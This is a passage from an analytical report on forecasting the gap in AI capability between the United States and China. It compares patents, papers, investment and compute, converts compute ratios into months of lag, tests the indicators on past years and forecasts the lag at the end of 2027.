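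Fang and colleagues use a much more accurate classifier and still find that China has overtaken the United States in AI patents per year. But AI accounts for a similar share of patents in both countries, 11 per cent of American patents since 1976 and 12 per cent of Chinese patents since 2010. Much of China's lead therefore comes from granting more patents of every kind.

American AI patents have more influence on later inventions than Chinese ones, if citations are a fair guide. They receive 51.9 per cent of all citations of AI patents, compared with 29.8 per cent for Chinese patents. Ten years after publication, 19 per cent of American AI patents remain uncited, compared with 44 per cent of Chinese ones. Stanford HAI contrasts the 51.9 per cent with the American share of patents, 12.1 per cent, but this exaggerates the difference because the citations are to patents granted between 2010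 and 2024, while the 12.1 per cent is for 2024 alone. The American share of new patents was as high as 42.8 per cent in 2015, and older patents have had longer to attract citations.

Sources disagree about whether China or the United States learns more from the other. Stanford HAI writes that American patent filings often cite Chinese patents and that Chinese filings cite American ones far less. Fang and colleagues find that Chinese inventors depend more on recent American technology than American inventors do on recent Chinese technology, and that Americans cite Chinese patents more heavily outside core AI. The second account fits the evidence from scientific papers better, since Chinese researchers cite American work far more than the reverse.

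Critics often say that Chinese universities and state-owned companies file patents to meet official targets. The large share of uncited patents is consistent with this. However, Fang and colleagues found that private Chinese companies were more likely to cite patents from universities and state bodies than patents from other private companies. That would be odd if most public-sector patents were filed only to meet targets. Neither result shows how many patents were filed only for that reason.

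### What companies no longer publish

Publications have become a poor guide to frontier models because the organisations that write most of the papers no longer build the models. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities made one. In 2024, companies produced about 11 per cent of the AI papers for which the type of institution was known.

Places with many AI papers or citations can produce few notable models. European papers received 19.5 per cent of AI citations in 2024, far more than American papers, but Europe produced only two notable models in 2025. The United States produced 50, or 59 by the count in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). India published slightly more AI papers than the United States but does not appear in Stanford HAI's list of countries with notable models in 2025.

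Companies used to publish more of their best research. Industry alone produced 19 of the top 100 papers in 2022 but only six in 2024. Stanford HAI explains that many industrial laboratories now publish less often or give fewer details. Developers kept the training code secret for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. Lynch reports that average scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that developers often disclose the least about the most capable models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 was among the most cited papers of 2023, although it omitted the model's size and training details.

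Chinese laboratories that release open-weight models tend to explain more about how they made them. Stanford HAI's charts of training data include DeepSeek-V3 and Zhipu's GLM-4.6, while the leading American laboratories now often withhold such figures. This difference makes China's research look stronger in publication data than it is. American laboratories can also learn from a published Chinese method without publishing anything in return.

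The American lead could be larger than the top 100 shows, because companies keep some research secret. Suppose American companies had published ten more papers good enough for the 2024 list, and these had displaced ten others in proportion to each country's share. The United States would have had about 51 papers and China 37, so the American lead would have grown from five papers to about 14. Nobody knows how many such papers went unpublished.

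### What publications can still predict

Papers remain a useful sign of how many people in a country can do a given kind of research. By Qiu and colleagues' count, China's share of articles in leading computer science journals rose from 2.4 per cent in 2000 to 42.5 per cent in 2021. Most of that rise came before Chinese laboratories came within months of the American frontier. Europe's experience suggests that a strong research base is not enough without the money and chips to use it.

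Patents also show how widely AI skills have spread within a country. Fang and colleagues find that AI patenting in China moved quickly from the first few cities to many others, while in the United States it stayed concentrated in the original centres. China's pattern suggests that many regions will be able to apply AI, even if only a few laboratories can train frontier models.

The subjects of a country's patents can indicate which fields it will enter. Chinese patents in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, increased sharply after 2020, a few years before Chinese language models became competitive. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power, so its companies are more likely to use AI in turbines than to build a rival to GPT. However, data on papers and patents are published late. The index published in April 2026 only covers them up to 2024,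 and a laboratory can release several generations of models in that time.

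## How to forecast relative national progress from several indicators

In 2025, investment figures pointed to an overwhelming American lead and publication counts to a Chinese one, while the best models were months apart. A forecaster can still use all of these measures by working in this order:

1. State the outcome and the date precisely enough for someone else to score the forecast.
2. Choose indicators by how early they move.
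3. Convert them to one unit, such as months of lag.
4. Test them on past years.
5. Give a range, and name the events that would change it.

### Stating the outcome

"China will catch up" is too vague to score. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* includes a better prediction, that a Chinese laboratory will overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard, but people could still disagree about which leaderboards are major. In July 2026, according to scaling01, Moonshot's Kimi K3 led the WebDev Arena, which compares the web pages that models build. It was about five months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the prediction came true that month only if the WebDev Arena counts as major.

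The forecaster must also choose whether to measure the lag backwards or forwards. All the lags given so far, including K3's five months, are backward lags. scaling01 also estimates a forward lag, which is how long Chinese models will take to match today's best American model. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and on trend, Chinese models would reach its estimated score in March 2027, 11 months later. The forward lag is longer because American models were improving faster on this index. The forward lag is the right measure for a government that wants to know how long a new capability will stay in one country, but the backward lag is easier to score because it isn't a forecast.

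### Converting a ratio into a lag

Suppose the largest American training run uses R times as much compute as the largest Chinese one, and American runs grow by a factor of g each year. The Chinese run is then as large as the American one was this many years ago:

lag in years = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

If American runs grow by a factor of g = 4 each year, they grow 16-fold in two years, so a ratio of 16 means a lag of two years. A ratio of 6 means a lag of 1.3 years, and a ratio of 23 means 2.3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at 5, which shortens those two lags to 1.1 and 1.9 years. A very large difference in resources can therefore mean a fairly short lag, because at fivefold annual growth, doubling the ratio adds only about five months.

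Comparing spending requires a different growth rate from comparing compute. Epoch AI finds that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, more slowly than compute, because each dollar spent on chips buys about 49 per cent more performance every year. Together, these figures imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year (3.5 × 1.49).

| Ratio | Lag if g = 2.5 (growth in new chip capacity) | Lag if g = 3.5 (growth in training costs) | Lag if g = 5 (growth in training compute) |
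|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 1 | 23 months | 17 months | 13 months |
| 9 to 1 | 29 months | 21 months | 16 months |
| 23 to 1 | 41 months | 30 months | 23 months |

The growth rate of 5 may not last. Part of it came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their economic limit, about nine months, in 2027. Laboratories have also increased their compute faster than the world makes chips by taking a larger share of the supply, which Epoch AI points out they can't do for long. If g fell to 2.5, the same 9 to 1 ratio would mean a lag of 29 months instead of 16, because the leader's compute would take longer to grow ninefold.

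### Why actual lags are shorter

China's compute stock implies a lag of 16 months, but Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Individual models can differ far more from the formula. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four weeks before xAI announced Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much training compute as R1 but scored slightly lower. The formula would have put R1 nearly three years behind Grok 3.

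One reason is that ideas spread. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less compute, and a follower can often use those methods soon after the leader does. If better methods multiply the value of compute by a each year, and the follower learns them d years late, the formula becomes:

lag in years = (ln(R) + d × ln(a)) ÷ ln(g × a)

Suppose the leader has nine times the follower's compute, and compute grows fivefold each year. The follower is then 16 months behind. Now suppose better methods also triple the value of compute each year. The lag falls to 10 months if the follower learns every method immediately, and to 11 months if it learns each one three months late.

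Leaders also use much of their compute to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025. The five leading developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year, just over a third of the American stock. Serving customers shortens the lag only if Chinese developers devote a larger share of their compute to research than American developers do. If Chinese developers used 80 per cent for research and American developers used 50, the American lead in research compute would be 5.6 to 1, and the lag with shared methods would fall to about eight months.

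That is close to the observed average, but the threefold gain and the 80 per cent share are assumptions, and companies such as ByteDance also serve very large numbers of users. The calculation shows only that a lag of several months is compatible with a ninefold compute gap.

Distillation may shorten the lag further. scaling01 notes that Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation could explain this, but so could training for public tests, or choosing to examine the two fastest-improving Chinese laboratories.

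### The indicators side by side

An indicator is most useful for forecasting the period in which its effects appear. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, so capital expenditure affects models for several years. Chips already installed matter for the next training run.

| Indicator | United States to China | When it is most informative | Lag it implies for China | Main weakness |
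|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | 23 to 1 | One to two years ahead | 30 months | Omits most company and state money |
| Capital expenditure, 2026 | About 6 to 1 | One to three years ahead | 17 months | Includes equipment for serving users |
| Compute stock, end of 2025 | 9 to 1 | About one year ahead | 16 months | Depends on estimates of smuggling |
| Leading researchers, 2025 | 0.8 to 1 | About ten years ahead | None | Misses engineers who don't publish |
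| AI papers, 2024 | 0.4 to 1 | Several years ahead | None | Companies keep important work secret |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 0.16 to 1 | Uncertain | None | Reflects where companies file |
| Notable models, 2025 | 1.7 to 1 | After release | Cannot be converted | Counts models without measuring quality |
| Benchmarks, 2026 | Not a ratio | After release | 3 to 8 months | Public tests may hide part of the gap |

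The lags for money use a growth rate of 3.5, and the lag for compute uses 5. Averaging the column would be a mistake because the first three rows describe much of the same money at different stages.

### Testing the indicators on 2022 and 2023

The best Chinese models of late 2025 scored about 145 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that level in April, so China was about eight and a half months behind at the end of the year. Estimates of the gap in 2026 range from three to eight months. A good indicator from 2022 or 2023 should have predicted gaps of this size.

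*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) puts 2023 private investment at $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. No comparable estimate of national compute exists for that year, but one company from each country can serve as a proxy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had about 10,000 A100 chips, each roughly a third as fast as an H100.

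| Indicator | United States to China | What a forecaster would have expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2023 | 8.7 to 1 | Lag of 21 months | 8.5 months at the end of 2025, 3 to 8 in 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute against High-Flyer's, 2023 | About 32 to 1 | Lag of 26 months | DeepSeek-R1 was about 4 months behind in January 2025 |
| Notable models, 2023 | 61 to 15 | A clear American lead | The lead continued but was short |
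| Leading researchers, 2022 | 1.7 to 1 | A narrowing American lead | The lead narrowed |
| AI papers, 2023 | 0.4 to 1 | A Chinese lead | American models stayed ahead |

Investment and compute correctly indicated the leader but greatly overstated the lag. The investment ratio also moved in the wrong direction, rising from 8.7 to 1 in 2023 to 23 to 1 in 2025 while the lag stayed well below its maximum of 14 months. This test is not quite complete, because some of the money raised in 2025 is paying for models that will appear in 2027.

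Talent was the best indicator of the direction of change. China's share of leading researchers had risen from 11 per cent in 2019 to 27 per cent in 2022, and a forecaster who extended that trend would have expected Chinese laboratories to improve, but could not have estimated from researcher numbers by how many months. A forecaster who relied on papers would have picked the wrong leader.

The test covers only one pair of countries and about three years of data, so it can identify bad indicators more easily than the best one. It also suggests that any elaborate forecast should be more accurate than assuming that the lag will stay near its recent average, a standard that none of the ratios in the table would have met.

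### How published forecasts have done

Expectations before DeepSeek-R1 were mixed. In November 2024, two months before its release, Fattorini and colleagues wrote that the United States had "pulled ahead" of China and still had a large lead on many measures. They cite a May 2024 Business Insider article in which Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, argued that China couldn't catch up, and a New York Times article from that July headlined "China Is Closing the A.I. Gap With the United States". The Times article proved more accurate about models, so R1 was a bigger surprise to people who followed investment than to people who followed Chinese open models.

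In May 2025, Recorded Future estimated that Chinese models lagged American ones by three to six months. It judged that China was unlikely to gain a lasting lead over the United States on its desired timeline, although Chinese models might sometimes lead in particular areas. This assessment has held up fairly well. The lag was longer at the end of 2025, but most estimates for 2026 overlap with the three-to-six-month range, and K3's web design results show a temporary lead.

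Forecasts that extend trend lines depend heavily on which index they use. scaling01's lines for the two countries cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on Epoch's. The Artificial Analysis index has a maximum of 100 and gives much of its weight to agents and shorter coding tasks, while Epoch's has no upper limit and adjusts for the difficulty of each benchmark. Epoch's index is safer for forecasting general ability, though its scores have wide error ranges.

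Some forecasts were too slow. scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, and no earlier than 7 November. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 27 October, and the British AI Security Institute found its hacking ability comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model. If its general ability is similar, Moonshot got there about two months before scaling01's expected date. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) predicted in August that China would have Mythos-level capability "within months", which looks right.

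Forecasts about chips have so far been more reliable than forecasts about models. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicted that Chinese chips would remain expensive and behind the frontier through 2027 and 2028, with large-scale domestic production possible in the early 2030s. Current estimates of Huawei's output and technology still fit that prediction. Factories are easier to forecast than models because companies plan factories years ahead and need machines that few suppliers make.

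The 101 forecasters in Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) expect the United States to lead by 2.4 to 3.1 months on 1 January 2027, depending on the benchmark. The question compares the United States with all other countries, so its lead over China must be at least as long.

### Composite rankings

A composite index combines many indicators into one score. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool uses 42 indicators for 36 countries. For each indicator, the highest country gets 100 points, the lowest gets zero, and the rest fall in proportion between them. The tool then takes a weighted average within each of eight groups, such as research and economy, and combines the group scores in another weighted average. Four senior members of the AI Index team each proposed weights, and the tool uses the median of their proposals.

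For 2023, Fattorini and colleagues score the United States at 70.06 points, China at 40.17 and the United Kingdom at 27.21. These scores can't be converted into a lag between countries, because no indicator measures how well a country's models perform. The number of notable models makes up 3.7 per cent of the total weight, the same as internet speed and less than having a national AI strategy, which makes up 4.4 per cent.

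Private investment makes up 15.87 per cent of the economy group's weight, and that group makes up 22.86 per cent of the total, so private investment's overall weight is only 3.6 per cent. Removing it while keeping the group's weight the same would reduce the American lead over China from 29.9 points to about 27.5, and the top two places would not change. But four other indicators also come from Quid's deal data, and the five together make up 15 per cent of the total weight.

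Private investment has more influence within the economy group, which Stanford also publishes as an "economic competitiveness" ranking. Luxembourg ranks third there because it scores well on rates such as AI hiring and the concentration of AI workers. The table shows the effect of changing the weight of private investment from its default of 10. It treats Luxembourg's own private investment as negligible.

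| Weight of private investment | United States | China | Luxembourg | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (default) | 59.3 | 27.1 | 26.3 | United States, China, Luxembourg |
| 5 | 55.8 | 28.4 | 28.5 | United States, Luxembourg, China |
| 0 | 51.6 | 30.0 | 31.2 | United States, Luxembourg, China |
| Private investment only | 100 | 11.5 | 0 | United States, China, Luxembourg |

Halving one weight puts Luxembourg ahead of China. Few people would call Luxembourg the stronger AI power, so the ranking is a poor guide to capability whichever weight the user chooses. Small changes in investment can also reorder the middle of the overall ranking. France was 0.18 points behind the United Arab Emirates in 2023, and another $3.3 billion of private investment would have closed that gap.

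The scaling can also lower a country's score while its investment rises. China's private investment rose by 60 per cent, from $7.8 billion in 2023 to $12.4 billion in 2025, but fell from 11.5 per cent of the American figure to 4.3 per cent. On the tool's scale, China would lose almost two thirds of its points for private investment.

Missing data can also affect the result, because the tool fills each gap with the median for all countries. China had no data for 17 per cent of the indicators for 2023. Several of the economic indicators come from LinkedIn, which is a poor source on China, so part of China's economic score probably reflects a typical country rather than China.

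Later scores diverged from the evidence on models. Aigazine reports that the United States scored 78.60 and China 36.95 in the 2025 edition, widening the gap from 30 points to 42. The two editions are not strictly comparable because Stanford changed some data and measures. India's score fell from 25.54 to 21.59 between editions, but its rank rose from fourth to third, as Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* confirms.

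The Observer's Global AI Index ranks India very differently, placing it below Taiwan, which is 16th. According to Taiwan News, the index covers 93 countries with 108 indicators in three groups, one of which is investment. Its top five are the United States, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and South Korea, whereas Stanford's ranking for 2023 placed Singapore only tenth. The two indices agree on the top two countries, whose positions are rarely disputed, but differ widely on countries whose order is less obvious.

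Goujon and colleagues avoid some of these problems by rating eight parts of the AI industry separately. They compare China with the United States and a group of its allies, and find rough parity in models, allied dominance in chips and cloud computing, and a Chinese lead in energy. A forecaster can use such ratings for a specific purpose, such as judging who could supply factory robots, without deciding how to weight megawatts against research papers. The "parity" in models reflects adoption as well as performance, so it doesn't contradict a lag of several months.

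### What investment data are still good for

Investment data can show who can afford the next generation of models. If training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, they rise tenfold in less than two years. A laboratory that keeps up today, with excellent researchers and efficient methods, may still be unable to afford the model after next. Measures of talent, papers or current performance would not reveal this.

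If a new model costs $1 billion this year and its successors follow the trend, they would cost $3.5 billion, $12 billion and $43 billion in the next three years. A laboratory with the $23 billion that DeepSeek raised in 2026 could pay for the first three models, which cost about $17 billion in total, but not for the fourth. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is four times the total private AI investment Quid recorded in China in 2025.

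Funding rounds also become public within weeks, much sooner than data on papers and patents. Because investors are betting on future sales, a sudden change in what they will pay can be an early sign that a laboratory's prospects have changed.

This argument supports using investment data more narrowly than most national comparisons do, to judge whether at least one or two developers in a country can pay for the next training run. That requires data on the leading developers' recent fundraising, cash flow and borrowing capacity, including those of groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance that can pay from other businesses. Once several developers can pay, another thousand small start-ups raise the national total without bringing the country any closer to the frontier. If only one can, the country's place near the frontier depends on that company's next funding round.

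### A forecast for the end of 2027

The outcome to forecast is the backward lag between the best publicly released Chinese model and the American frontier on 31 December 2027, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Five months is a reasonable starting estimate, because it is midway between the three-month lag Sebastian Raschka measured on another general index in December 2026 and the seven-month average since 2023. It is also close to K3's lag on Epoch's index in July.

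Chip access changes the compute ratio, which is now about 9 to 1. Rhodium Group's December estimates for 2027 are 7 to 1 if Chinese companies can rent from American cloud companies, and 12 to 1 under strict enforcement without H200 exports. With g at 5 and methods that triple the value of compute each year, the adjustments are:

Easier access: ln(7 ÷ 9) ÷ ln(15) = −0.09 years, or about −1 month

Tighter access: ln(12 ÷ 9) ÷ ln(15) = 0.11 years, or about +1 month

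Tighter access could also delay releases, as Moonshot has warned. If China had only one laboratory, doubling the interval between major models from six months to 12 would add three months to the average lag, because the lag grows until the next release. The forecast adds only two months because China has several laboratories and part of the delay also results from the same compute shortage.

| | Easier chip access | Tighter chip access |
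|---|---|---|
| Starting lag | 5 months | 5 months |
| Change in compute ratio | −1 month | +1 month |
| Slower releases | None | +2 months |
| Central forecast | 4 months | 8 months |
| Plausible range | 1 to 8 months | 4 to 14 months |

The upper end of the range for tighter access is the longest lag since 2023, and the lower end of the range for easier access allows for a Chinese release shortly before the deadline. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes tighter access more likely, but Rhodium Group expects a mixture of the two policies. Weighting the cases equally gives a forecast lag of six months, with perhaps a four in five chance that it will be between 2 and 12 months. The chance that a Chinese model will lead on that date is small, perhaps one in 20, since every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. These probabilities are judgements, because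 the record is too short to calculate them.

Several developments should change the forecast:

- **H200 deliveries.** Rhodium Group reported that shipments to China began in August 2026. If the American stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach about 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. At 12 to 1, China would have 8.6 million. Three million H200s would raise that to 11.6 million and bring the ratio back to 9 to 1, which would remove one month from the tighter forecast and probably some of the release delay.
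- **The dates of the next Chinese flagships.** If Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all go without a major release for the first half of 2027, the tighter forecast becomes more likely. One late model means much less.
- **Chinese memory and large data centres.** Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Horinger site to grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million. Much faster growth at Horinger would be a reason to shorten the forecast.
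- **American release policy.** scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic held back their strongest models in mid-2026 because of legal uncertainty. Longer delays would shorten only the measured lag.
- **Access to American models.** Effective limits on distillation would lengthen the lag. A wider gap between public and private test results would suggest that the general index is hiding part of the lag.
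- **Funding for Chinese laboratories.** A failed funding round at a leading laboratory would matter more for models in 2028 than for those in 2027, because the laboratory would already have paid for much of the compute behind its next release.
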